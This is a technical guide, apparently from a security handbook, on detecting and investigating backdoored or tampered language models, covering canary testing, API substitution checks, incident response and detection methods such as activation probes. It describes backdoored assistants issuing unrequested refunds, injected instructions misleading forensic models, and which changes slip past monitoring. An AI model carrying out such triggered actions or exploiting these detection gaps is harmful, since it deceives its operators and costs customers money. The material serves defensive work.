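Comparing today's answer with the stored one word for word is the simplest test, but it rarely works for long answers, even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes an experiment in which a large Qwen model was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

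The differences start with rounding, which makes a total depend on the order of the additions. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1.

In the ordinary calculation that produces a token, a server that receives exactly the same batch of requests produces exactly the same numbers. The numbers vary because the batch size changes with the number of other people using the server, and this changes the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab found that the common explanation, that processors run many calculations in parallel and add up the results in whatever order they finish, is wrong for this calculation.

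The researchers rewrote the relevant routines to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical, but a test job on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26.

Later software has reduced this slowdown. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode in SGLang, a program for serving language models. In 50 trials of one test, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs, and the new mode produced one. The new mode was about 34 per cent slower on average, and LMSYS recommends it mainly for debugging and reproducibility. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that on shared servers, a single request that needs a repeatable answer can force the whole batch through the slower routines. In its example, throughput fell by 56 per cent.

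Some APIs let customers set a seed, a number that fixes the random choices made during sampling. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls only those choices, not the effect of batch size. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that answers from OpenAI's API still diverged across thousands of queries with fixed seeds, though only at a small number of token positions.

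Hardware also affects a model's output. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compares 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size, all at temperature zero. With 16-bit numbers, one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of up to 9 per cent. With 32-bit numbers, the variation almost vanished. A team that moves its canary tests to different machines should therefore record a new baseline, even if the model file is the same.

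A company that runs its own model could run canary prompts on one server configured to always give the same output for the same input. A single changed token would show that the weights, software, hardware or input had changed. Testing this server would not reveal tampering with the others, so the team would still have to test the machines that serve customers.

On those machines, engineers need to measure how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that token probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 vary significantly between runs, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly vary. Prompts with one obvious answer therefore give steadier readings. Short answers also help, since the Feynman answers were identical for their first 102 tokens.

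### How many prompts it takes to see a rare behaviour

Suppose a behaviour appears on each relevant prompt with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of seeing it at least once in n prompts is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

For a 95 per cent chance, n must be at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p), or about 3 ÷ p when p is small.

| The behaviour appears on | Prompts needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
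|---|---|
| 1 prompt in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

By the same arithmetic, 299 normal answers with no abnormal ones are good evidence that the model answers abnormally less than 1 per cent of the time on prompts of that kind, but they do not prove that it never does.

The test prompts need to be relevant. If the courier firm's assistant misbehaves in 1 per cent of refund requests, asking it 299 questions about opening hours will not reveal the problem. Sending one refund request 299 times is also worse than sending 299 different ones, because the misbehaviour may depend on a detail missing from that request.

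Adding more random tests is a poor way to look for a backdoor that rarely activates, because the number of prompts required soon becomes impractical. At 20,000 conversations a day, the courier firm takes 150 days to handle three million. If the trigger appears in one prompt in a million and activates the backdoor only 8 per cent of the time, the firm needs about 37 million prompts.

### Comparing two refusal rates

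Engineers more often need to know whether a rate has changed. Suppose the assistant used to refuse 2 per cent of requests and the team wants to notice a rise to 5 per cent. The number of prompts depends on two choices. The significance level is the chance of raising an alarm when nothing has changed, usually 5 per cent. Power is the chance of detecting a real change of the chosen size, usually 80 per cent. The standard approximation for the number of prompts per version is

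n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²,

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5 per cent significance level in a two-sided test and 0.84 to 80 per cent power. With p₁ = 0.02 and p₂ = 0.05,

n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0475) ÷ 0.0009 ≈ 585.

The team therefore needs about 585 answers each from the old and new versions. A typical result would be 12 refusals from the old version and 29 from the new one. With only 100 answers from each, the expected counts would be two and five, a difference that chance could easily produce.

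Smaller changes take many more prompts to detect. Distinguishing a rate of 2 per cent from 3 per cent takes about 3,800 prompts per version, while distinguishing 2 per cent from 10 per cent takes only about 135. A team should decide what size of change would matter before it chooses how many prompts to run.

The formula assumes that every answer comes from a separate prompt. Suppose the team sends each of 59 prompts ten times, and answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5. Those 590 answers estimate the refusal rate on customers' requests in general about as precisely as one answer to each of 107 separate prompts would [590 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5)]. Repeats still help the team detect a change on the canary prompts themselves.

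### Repeated tests and false alarms

Automated monitoring runs many comparisons, and some will cross the threshold by chance. A team that tests 50 measures every day at the 1 per cent level can expect about 183 false alarms a year (50 × 365 × 0.01), or one every two days.

Real changes are far less common. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 API endpoints, each one model from one provider, and found about 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. At that rate, only about one alarm in 200 would reflect a real change, and most of those changes would probably be the provider's own updates. Engineers who receive so many false alarms are likely to stop reading them.

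The easiest remedy is to test fewer measures. If the team picks five measures to trigger alarms and keeps the other 45 for investigation, it can expect 18 false alarms a year instead of 183.

The team can also divide the significance level by the number of measures, which is called the Bonferroni correction. With 50 measures, a 1 per cent level becomes 0.02 per cent for each test, and the team can expect about four false alarms a year. The stricter level requires more data. To detect a rise in refusals from 2 to 5 per cent with 80 per cent power, the team needs about 870 prompts per version at the 1 per cent level and 1,550 at 0.02 per cent.

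The team can also repeat any test that raises an alarm, using fresh answers, and act only if the second result agrees. This reduces 183 false alarms to about two. It also misses more real changes, because two tests with 80 per cent power will both detect a real change only 64 per cent of the time.

Researchers who monitor live APIs use stricter rules. Chauvin and colleagues reported a change only when their measure rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and exceeded a fixed minimum. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) required the measure to stay below a threshold for at least four days and then above it for at least four more. That rule suits a study of how often providers change their models, but a team worried about stolen data can't wait four days. It might check every alarm briefly and fully investigate only those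 that persist.

CUSUM, a method from 1954, adds up small deviations over time. Chauvin and colleagues suggest it as a possible improvement to their method. Suppose the courier firm's normal refusal rate is 2 per cent. Each day the team subtracts 3.5 points from the day's rate and adds the result to a running total, which is never allowed to fall below zero. The team raises an alarm when the total passes 5. If the rate rises to 5 per cent, the total grows by 1.5 a day and triggers the alarm on the fourth day. A single day at 6 per cent adds 2.5, and two normal days bring the total back to zero.

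### Checking which model an API serves

Customers of an API can't hash the provider's weights, but they can test whether the API's answers still come from the same model. Researchers have mostly studied these tests as a way to detect cheaper substitute models and unannounced updates, but the tests can also reveal some kinds of tampering.

Gao and colleagues developed one of the earlier tests in 2024. The customer sends the same prompts to a trusted copy of the model and to the API, then compares the answers position by position. If both sets come from the same model, an answer from the API should match the trusted answers about as closely as those match one another. To check whether a difference between the sets could be due to chance, the customer can pool the answers, split them at random many times and measure the difference after each split.

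In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4 per cent against quantised or watermarked models. The researchers then tested 31 commercial endpoints serving Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 each. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. The test did not identify the cause, which could have been quantisation or a badly implemented setting.

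Token probabilities contain more information than text. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x", requested one token in reply, and recorded the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. They made repeated requests at two different times and averaged each token's log probability at each time, giving a_i and b_i for token i. Their measure of change was the average of |a_i − b_i| over all the tokens they had seen, and they used shuffling to judge whether it was larger than chance would explain.

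Researchers tested token-probability tracking on five small models, which they altered in 290 ways by fine-tuning them, adding random noise or deleting weights. They scored each detection method by the chance that it ranked an altered model as more suspicious than an unaltered one, so guessing would score 0.5. Token-probability tracking scored 0.915, and Gao and colleagues' test scored 0.670. Hourly monitoring with token-probability tracking would cost $0.14 a year instead of $146 at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

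In more than four months of hourly monitoring, the researchers detected 37 suspected changes on 29 of the 189 live endpoints. When they asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two said they could not share details and two did not reply, so these detections remain unconfirmed. The method also has limited coverage, because only 23 per cent of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned token probabilities.

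Chauvin and colleagues removed that requirement in 2026 by looking for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely first token. At temperature zero, the model sometimes answers such a prompt with one token and sometimes with the other, and a tiny change in the weights can make it choose the same one every time. To find these prompts, they sent each short candidate three times and kept those that produced more than one answer. They recorded 50 answers to each of five prompts, then later collected three more answers to each.

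Three answers can agree by chance. If two tokens are exactly tied, this happens a quarter of the time, but the chance of it happening on all five prompts is about 0.001 (0.25^5). Using several prompts therefore protects against false alarms.

This test scored 0.9 on a similar set of altered models, and hourly monitoring cost $2.20 a year. The researchers found at least one suitable prompt on 78 per cent of 131 live endpoints. In a separate trial they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight persistent changes. One provider, Together AI, confirmed in its public changelog that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one.

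A provider might replace the model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for this. The customer runs the advertised model's weights on each answer from the API and scores how surprising the answer is compared with what the model's entropy predicts. Honest providers use different temperatures and settings, which tend to shift all the scores together, so the customer chooses one temperature that brings the batch's average score close to zero. The customer then counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising.

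To set the alarm threshold, the researchers ran the advertised model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. The false-alarm rate stayed below 7 per cent on each of the 26 endpoints that they had classed as honest. When a tenth of 200 requests went to another model, the test's power (its probability of detecting the substitution) was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 test settings. Adapted versions of two older tests, including Gao and colleagues', had no power in the settings where the researchers compared them.

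The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model. When it came from the developer's own platform and wrote long answers, the test's statistical power never exceeded 0.07. A backdoored copy may resemble the original even more closely and so be harder to detect. However, in 79 to 99 per cent of trials, Mei and colleagues flagged an endpoint that adds its own system prompt. They did not want this alarm, but it suggests that the method could help reveal an altered prompt.

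| Method | What the customer needs | Size of one test |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues (answer matching) | Text from the API, and a trusted copy or earlier answers from it | About 250 answers from each side |
| Chauvin and colleagues, 2025 (token probabilities) | Token probabilities and an earlier recording | About 10 one-token answers from each period |
| Chauvin and colleagues, 2026 (tied tokens) | Text and an earlier recording | 15 one-token answers, after 250 for the recording |
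| Mei and colleagues (surprising answers) | Text and the advertised model's weights | 200 answers |

Teams can run stronger checks if the provider cooperates. *DiFR* (2025) describes two. The first compares the model's output tokens with those from a trusted copy of the model using the same seed, and reliably detects wrong settings given 5,000 to 10,000 tokens. The second compares internal activations and can detect small quantisation errors from a single token.

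Gateways that resell access to other companies' models present a similar problem. *KBF* (2026) proposes comparing a suspect reseller with the official API by testing which facts each can recall at the edge of the model's knowledge. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) uses a small pilot to estimate how many queries an audit will need, then estimates what share of traffic goes to a different model. *KBF* warns that false alarms can implicate honest resellers, which is a good reason to repeat a test before accusing anyone.

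### Why these tests miss an absent trigger

All these tests examine a model's behaviour only on the prompts it receives. If a backdoored model behaves exactly like the original whenever the trigger is absent, and the customer's prompts don't contain the trigger, both models' answers come from the same distribution. A test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate will then flag the backdoored model 5 per cent of the time, just as it would a clean model, and collecting more answers will not raise that rate.

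*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers, likewise notes that passing Gao and colleagues' test does not certify that a provider is serving the right model, because the test covers only the samples it evaluates.

Installing a backdoor by fine-tuning may also change the model's behaviour on unrelated prompts. The test based on tied tokens scored 0.87 even for models fine-tuned for a single step. A customer who recorded a baseline before the attack might therefore notice a change, but would not learn whether there was a trigger or what it was. None of these experiments included a backdoored model, so it is unclear how often this would happen.

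Chauvin and colleagues found that changes made by training a small adapter were harder to detect than ordinary fine-tuning, so an attacker who uses this method may escape notice more easily. In one of their small models, a single training step with an adapter moved the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of full fine-tuning.

If the backdoor was there when the team recorded its baseline, there is no change to detect. The courier firm's "blue pallet" backdoor was in place before the assistant went live, so a baseline from launch day would match every later test.

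## Handling the first report of odd behaviour

Canary tests cover only the prompts on their list, so the first evidence of a compromise may come from a customer, a colleague or an accountant. Most reports of odd behaviour have ordinary causes. The engineer on duty has to judge each report while preserving the evidence and containing any damage.

At the courier firm, someone in the finance team notices a £40 refund that nobody requested. According to the log, a customer had asked when a depot closes. The assistant gave the right time, then called the refund tool.

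### The steps in order

1. Save the full prompt, settings, output and version identifiers. The same input may produce a different answer next time, so this record may be the only copy of the behaviour.
2. Limit harm. The firm could require a member of staff to approve each refund. This comes before the tests because they can take hours, and the assistant is still serving customers.
3. Repeat the saved request, using dummy tools so that no real money moves. The prompt should contain the original date and other automatic fields, because a backdoor may depend on one of them. A behaviour that appears in 8 per cent of runs takes 36 runs to give a 95 per cent chance of seeing it again.
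4. Send the same request to the known-good copy, with the same settings and on the same type of server. If only the live system issues the refund, the cause is probably something that changed after the team stored the copy.
5. Check hashes and change records, starting with the components that could explain the difference. Repeating a prompt can't show who changed a file or whether anyone approved it.
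6. Write down a provisional cause, the evidence against it and the next test that could rule it out. The six questions that separate compromise from ordinary failures help here, and "unknown" is an acceptable answer. Without a written note, the next shift may treat a guess as a finding.
7. Escalate the report or close it. Before closing it, search the logs for other refunds that followed unrelated questions.

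If a team skips that last search or does it superficially, an incident can continue unnoticed on other systems, according to *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the third revision of NIST's general incident guide (SP 800-61). A closed report should also stay searchable, because a second unexplained refund a month later would make the first more important.

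### What to save

A screenshot of the conversation leaves out most of what the model received. The engineer needs the complete input, including retrieved passages and notes from previous sessions, along with the settings and version details that the team stores with each canary answer. The engineer should also record the seed, adapter, tokenizer, chat template and serving software.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards consortium OASIS Open, gives a similar list of fields to log in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025). The list adds the identity of the person or machine that made the request, the response time, and a session identifier that lets investigators match entries from different services. The framework also recommends deciding at the design stage how long to keep such data. If the courier firm deletes its logs after 14 days and the finance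 team checks refunds once a month, many records will be gone before anyone asks for them.

The engineer should store the saved record where nobody can edit it, along with its hash and a note of who collected it and when. Nelson and colleagues accept that a team may not follow formal chain-of-custody procedures for every incident, but they still treat the collected data as evidence whose integrity and origin the team must protect. They also recommend restricting access to the record, which in this case contains a customer's messages and payment details.

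API customers can save the provider's request identifier and ask the provider to keep its own logs for that request.

If engineers use a language model to summarise a long log, an instruction injected into the log could mislead that model. CoSAI warns that attackers can also target AI-based forensic tools, and suggests running them in an isolated environment.

### How restarting or retraining destroys evidence

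Restarting a server fixes many ordinary faults, so engineers often try it first. A restart also reloads the weights and erases whatever existed only in memory, such as altered weights, running processes and open network connections. If the odd behaviour then stops, the engineer has lost the best evidence of the cause. Some cloud systems automatically delete a server that seems faulty and start a new one, so the engineer may need to switch that feature off to preserve the evidence.

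A safer choice is to leave the server running but stop sending it customers' requests and cut its network connections to everything except the investigators' machines. The team can then copy what it needs. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which can be copied in less than two and a half minutes at one gigabyte a second.

Before trying to repair a suspect model, a team should keep the old weights, the training data and the training code. Retraining produces a different model, so earlier test results may no longer apply. If the team overwrites the old weights, nobody can search them for a trigger. The new model may also learn the same backdoor if the poisoned examples are still in the training data. In the *Sleeper Agents* experiments, adversarial training made the backdoors harder to detect, so a suspect model that seems better after more training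 may still be unsafe.

Milder measures can destroy evidence too. To contain an incident, CoSAI suggests steps such as resetting a model's memory, purging conversation histories and lowering the temperature. The first two can delete a planted instruction before anyone has read it. A lower temperature can make a rare behaviour disappear from the answers while its cause remains. CoSAI therefore recommends making forensic copies before containment, including of the weights and the database that holds retrieved passages.

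### When to act before collecting evidence

If money is leaving the firm or a model is giving dangerous medical advice, the engineer should stop the harm without waiting for a complete copy, using the action that changes the system least. Revoking the assistant's payment credentials, for example, stops refunds without affecting its weights, prompt or memory. If the only available switch shuts down the whole server, the engineer should use it, then write down the time and what the shutdown probably erased.

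If the system automatically logs every request, the engineer can contain the incident at once and save the log entry afterwards. OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) gives an example target of less than 15 minutes to begin containing a critical incident. A team that first has to work out how to export a prompt will struggle to meet that target, so teams should practise exporting prompts in advance.

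Leaving a suspect system running to watch what it does can be dangerous. Nelson and colleagues describe one version of this, in which a team redirects an attacker to an isolated environment to gather evidence. They warn that the attacker may gain further access during the delay, and they advise consulting the legal department first. With a refund assistant, the team can learn much of the same information by replaying requests with dummy tools.

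Someone also needs the authority to act. In CoSAI's example division of roles, an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline and an engineer carries it out. That suits a full shutdown, which may affect thousands of customers. For a payment tool, the firm can authorise the engineer on duty in advance to disable it, so that the assistant doesn't keep issuing refunds while someone wakes a manager.

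### How likely a compromise is

The engineer now has one suspicious sign, a tool call that nobody requested. To see how much it proves, assume that 1 report in 1,000 is due to compromise, and that this sign appears in 60 per cent of compromised cases and 3 per cent of ordinary ones. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The engineer then finds that the tool sent its request to an unfamiliar address, which is a second sign. Assume that this sign appears in 50 per cent of compromised cases and 0.1 per cent of ordinary ones, and that within each group the first sign does not change the probability of the second.

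| Out of 100,000 reports | Compromised | Ordinary | Probability of compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reports | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| With the first sign | 60 | 2,997 | 2% |
| With both signs | 30 | 3 | 91% |

The first sign appears in 60 per cent of compromised cases and is 20 times as common in them as in ordinary ones. But ordinary cases are so much more numerous that 98 per cent of the reports with this sign are false alarms. Engineers can easily mistake the 60 per cent for the probability that a report with this sign comes from a compromised case, which is 2 per cent.

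The same calculation is quicker with odds. Each independent sign multiplies the odds of compromise by its rate in compromised cases divided by its rate in ordinary cases:

(1 ÷ 999) × (0.60 ÷ 0.03) × (0.50 ÷ 0.001) ≈ 10.

Odds of 10 to 1 correspond to a probability of 10 ÷ 11, or about 91 per cent.

If the first sign is absent, the probability of compromise falls only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2,400, because 40 per cent of compromised cases don't show the sign.

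The result depends heavily on numbers a team rarely knows. If only 1 report in 10,000 is due to compromise, the same two signs give a probability of 50 per cent instead of 91. The 0.1 per cent rate for the second sign is also hard to establish. A team that has looked through 300 ordinary reports without finding an unfamiliar address can't rule out a true rate of 1 per cent, which would again reduce the probability to 50 per cent. An accurate incident record would therefore give a range and the assumptions behind it.

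### When two signs share a cause

Suppose the company that supplies the refund tool has just released a harmless update that causes both signs. The new description of the tool is vague, so the assistant calls the tool when nobody has asked for a refund. The update also sends requests to a new address.

Thirty compromised cases show both an unfamiliar address and an unrequested tool call. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, about 100 of the 99,900 ordinary reports also show an unfamiliar address. An engineer who assumed the signs were independent would expect only three of those 100 to show an unrequested tool call as well, and would put the probability of compromise at 30 ÷ 33, or about 91 per cent. But if updates like this one cause all 100, every one of them shows both signs, and the probability is 30 ÷ 130, or about 23 per cent.

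The error can be larger when a later sign only repeats the first. If an automatic alarm goes off whenever the assistant makes an unrequested tool call, the alarm adds no information, and the probability stays at 2 per cent however many such alarms the team receives. Complaints from three customers whose requests went to the same faulty server are not three independent signs either.

To avoid this mistake, the engineer should check how often the second sign appears among ordinary reports that already show the first. Here it appears in 100 out of 2,997, or about 3.3 per cent, so it multiplies the odds by 15 instead of 500. A team without such figures can still look for a release, server or document that would explain both signs. It can also look for a different kind of evidence. An unapproved edit to the system prompt would be more informative than another odd line in the tool log, because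 the supplier's update could not have caused it.

### Probability alone or probability and damage

A team can decide which reports to escalate by setting a minimum probability of compromise. This example uses the figures above and assumes that the signs are independent and that the team checks every report for both. A threshold of 10 per cent selects every report with an unfamiliar address, because that sign gives a probability of about 17 per cent even without an unrequested tool call. The team then investigates about 150 of every 100,000 reports and finds 50 of the 100 compromises. A threshold of 0.5 per cent selects every report with at least one of the signs. The team then finds 80 compromises but also investigates about 3,100 false alarms.

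Neither threshold takes account of what the system can do. The courier firm could instead compare the cost of containment with the loss it would prevent. If p is the probability of compromise, L the further loss that immediate containment would prevent if the system is compromised, and C the cost of containment, the firm should act when

p × L > C.

The refund assistant might issue 2,000 refunds of £200 before the investigation ends, so L is £400,000. Handling refunds by hand until then would cost £2,000. A second assistant writes advertisements and has no access to payments or customer data. An attacker could use it to embarrass the firm, which would cost perhaps £5,000. Taking it offline would cost £500.

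| Assistant and evidence | p | p × L | C | Contain now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds, neither sign checked | 0.1% | £400 | £2,000 | No |
| Refunds, first sign found, second not checked | 2% | £8,000 | £2,000 | Yes |
| Advertisements, first sign found, second not checked | 2% | £100 | £500 | No |
| Advertisements, both signs | 91% | £4,550 | £500 | Yes |

The team should contain the refund assistant immediately, even though the warning sign is probably a false alarm, because the assistant can quickly pay out money that the firm may not get back. For the same reason, Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, lists losses from AI agents' automated transactions among the incidents that could directly affect a business's survival.

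The formula understates the case for acting, because containment also prevents unwanted refunds caused by an ordinary bug. The firm can also lower C by choosing a milder measure, such as requiring approval only for refunds above £20. The team can reverse the disabling of a tool within minutes, so nobody needs to conclude that an attack has taken place before disabling it.

However, the formula needs a figure for the loss, and a team can't sensibly choose one for advice that might kill someone. For such harms, a fixed list of situations that always lead to containment is easier to apply and to defend afterwards.

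Published guidance also gives weight to damage. Nelson and colleagues say teams should not handle incidents in the order they arrive, and suggest ranking them by factors such as the importance of the system, the effect on its functions and data, and how easily the organisation could recover. OWASP scores an incident from 1 to 4 on several kinds of impact and takes the highest score as the overall severity, so a serious data breach counts as critical even if everything else still works. But OWASP applies this score once the team has declared an incident. If a team applied it to every odd report, almost anything involving the refund assistant would be critical, so engineers also need to estimate the probability.

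### Where the incident guides agree and what they leave out

The NIST, CoSAI and OWASP guides all recommend that teams check that a report describes a real incident, preserve evidence, set priorities by impact, and test a system before returning it to service. The NIST guide, by Nelson and colleagues, also recommends checking backups for signs of compromise before restoring from them.

The guides differ on when to collect evidence. CoSAI asks for copies before containment. OWASP says to contain a supply-chain attack immediately and in proportion to the business impact, but it lists the artefacts to preserve only after the recovery steps. A team that followed OWASP's headings in order could retrain a model before saving the old version. Nelson and colleagues leave each organisation to balance a quick recovery against a thorough investigation. A workable compromise is to save the log entry,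 contain the system in the least destructive way and then copy the rest of the evidence.

All three offer little help to an engineer whose model behaves oddly even though every hash matches. Nelson and colleagues leave out detailed procedures because these change too often to maintain in a fixed publication, so their guide has no special steps for model weights.

CoSAI's sample playbook for poisoned training data has two working steps. A program scans the data for anomalies, and a person reviews the scores. The playbook has no step for isolating a model that has already learned from the data or for deciding whether it can stay in service. CoSAI's playbook for prompt injection does include quarantining the session and alerting the security team.

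OWASP provides the most help with suspect weights. It recommends checking hashes, comparing the model with a clean one, examining its internal activity and trying possible triggers. But several of the tools it lists, such as Neural Cleanse, look for inputs that make a classifier change its answer, so engineers can't always apply them directly to a language model, which writes free text. OWASP also doesn't say how many tests to run or what result would justify keeping a model in service, perhaps because it wrote the guide for security staff in general and doesn't assume deep knowledge of generative AI.

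A firm therefore needs its own rule for this situation. If the behaviour recurs, the hashes match and nobody can explain it, the courier firm could keep the model away from payments and customer data while specialists search for a trigger. Rolling back to an earlier version is safe only if that version predates the poisoning, and the team may not yet know whether it does.

### Legal reporting duties

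Article 33 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires an organisation to notify the authorities of a personal data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. If the courier firm's assistant has sent customers' addresses to an outsider, that deadline may pass before engineers know whether the cause was a backdoor or a badly written tool. The incident record should therefore include when the team first knew that data had leaked.

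The EU AI Act's *Article 73* requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. The Act defines these by their consequences and includes malfunctions, so a provider may have to report an incident that nobody caused deliberately. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), one purpose of the duty is to give early warning of harmful patterns. The law firm Jones Walker (2025) puts the deadlines at two to 15 days, depending on the incident's type and severity.

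Under Article 73(6), a provider must also inform the authorities before altering the system during its investigation in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. Retraining a suspect model too early could therefore break the law as well as undermine the investigation.

The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, so providers should check which date applies to their reports. A parcel company's customer-service assistant may not count as high-risk.

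Other laws may apply at the same time. CoSAI points to EU rules for critical infrastructure and financial firms, and notes that all 50 US states have their own breach notification laws. It recommends taking legal advice, which is easier to do before an incident than within a 72-hour deadline.

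## Examining a suspect model for a backdoor

If odd behaviour recurs, every hash matches and nobody can explain it, the team suspects the weights. Specialists then examine a copy of the model, isolated from customers, using the prompts saved from the incident. A customer who can only exchange text with the model can do little more than try to trigger the behaviour and read the answers. A company that holds the model's files can also compare them with an earlier version, look at activations and test thousands of possible triggers.

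### Letting a model talk to itself

In self-feeding, a tester sends a model an ordinary question, then repeatedly sends its latest answer back as the next question. Hasan and Hossain (2026) tried this on six open-weight models with 3 to 15 billion weights in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*. They had fine-tuned each model to react to requests such as "show my login credentials" by printing the name of an attack, which stood in for a harmful action. They started from 20 everyday prompts, including requests for a joke and a coffee recipe, and ran each chain for up to ten steps.

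The planted behaviour appeared in 23 of the 120 chains and in five of the six models. Sending the same prompt ten times produced it for only one prompt on one model.

Self-feeding, in which a model's output is sent back to it as the user's message, can expose a backdoor because the model may write its own trigger. In one chain that began with "What is Python?", a Mistral model drifted into vague offers of help and, at the eighth step, wrote a request for database credentials. That request activated the backdoor when the researchers sent it back. The model produced the trigger easily because 80 per cent of its fine-tuning examples were poisoned. Hasan and Hossain put realistic poisoning rates at 1 to 3 per cent and did not test the method at those rates, where it could work much less well.

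They report false alarms on 0.17 per cent of steps with clean models, but a tester has to judge whole models. Two chains on the clean version of Llama-3.2 matched the list of suspicious words, one because it mentioned surveillance cameras. A tester who flagged every model with at least one match would therefore have flagged one of the six clean models and five of the six backdoored ones. Six models of each kind are too few to give a reliable rate. But if 1 downloaded model in 100 had a backdoor, only about 5 per cent of the models flagged at these rates would be backdoored.

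Stopping each chain after four steps would have avoided both false alarms and still caught the same five models. The researchers found that cut-off in the same data, so it still needs to be tested on other models. They also did not check whether the sixth model, Gemma-3, responds to its own trigger phrases, so its backdoor may never have worked.

Testers can do more if the provider returns token probabilities. Hasan and Hossain describe BAIT, a 2025 scanner that tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of an answer and extends it with tokens that are likely across many harmless prompts. This can expose a fixed malicious reply, because each word makes the next one likely even without the trigger. On 153 models, BAIT had an AUROC of 0.98, meaning a 98% chance of ranking a random backdoored model above a random clean one. It should be less useful against a backdoor whose output varies,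 such as one that writes insecure code.

### Comparing a model with the version before it

Many suspect models are fine-tuned versions of a public one. If specialists have both, they can look for what the fine-tuning changed. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared three ways of doing this:

- **Weights.** Subtract the old weights from the new ones and split the difference into its strongest components.
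- **Activations.** Run both models on the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts and average the difference in their internal activity.
- **Outputs.** Record which tokens the new model favours more than the old one at the start of 1,000 ordinary texts, and count how often each appears.

The weight comparison uses a standard decomposition,

ΔW = W_new − W_old = Σ σ_i u_i v_iᵀ,

where each v_i is a pattern of activity that the changed layer responds to, u_i is what the layer then adds to the model's internal state, and σ_i is the strength of the effect. The researchers translated each u_i into the tokens that it makes more likely, and so turned a table of numbers into a ranked list of words.

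Researchers planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights. One made it mention whales whenever the prompt contained a certain string. The best weight-based method ranked "whale" first, followed by fillers such as "the" and "for". The output comparison also ranked "whale" first. In 11 of 12 test settings, the best weight-based method ranked a word connected with the planted behaviour in the top ten of a 72,558-word vocabulary.

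An investigator would find this harder, because Petrowitsch and colleagues knew which words to look for. Words about whales stand out in a general assistant, but at the courier firm, "refund" at the top of the list would look like the normal result of training a model on customer service.

The researchers measured ranks, so they give no false-alarm rate. They did test for false leads by training a control model for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. For one backdoor, which made the model comply with harmful requests, the comparison gave high ranks to words associated with refusing, such as "illegal". The same words ranked high in the control because it had also been trained on refusals. Another method searched the weights for the trigger itself. It sometimes ranked the trigger first or second, but ranked it just as high in the control.

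A comparison therefore shows what the fine-tuning taught the model, whether or not any of it was malicious. If the courier firm's transcripts contained many innocent conversations about blue pallets, those words could top the list too. Specialists still have to test whether a suspicious word changes the model's behaviour. As with a baseline, the older version has to predate the poisoning.

### Activation probes

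A probe is a simple formula that uses a model's activations to predict what the model is about to do. In 2024 Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* described probes for the backdoored models from its earlier experiments. The researchers gave a model pairs of short exchanges in which someone asks whether it is doing something dangerous and it answers yes or no. Averaging the activations for each answer gives h_yes and h_no, and the simplest probe scores a new prompt x by

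score(x) = (h_yes − h_no) · h(x),

where h(x) is the model's activation at the end of the prompt. A high score means that this activation lies further in the "yes" direction.

The question and answers contained no information about the trigger or the planted behaviour. Even so, Anthropic reported AUROC scores above 0.99 for several base models, triggers and training methods, and for two behaviours (writing vulnerable code and insulting the user).

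A probe scores one prompt at a time, so it can reveal a backdoor only if somebody supplies a prompt that contains the trigger. It is most useful on prompts saved from the incident. An AUROC doesn't give the false-alarm rate, which depends on where the team sets the threshold.

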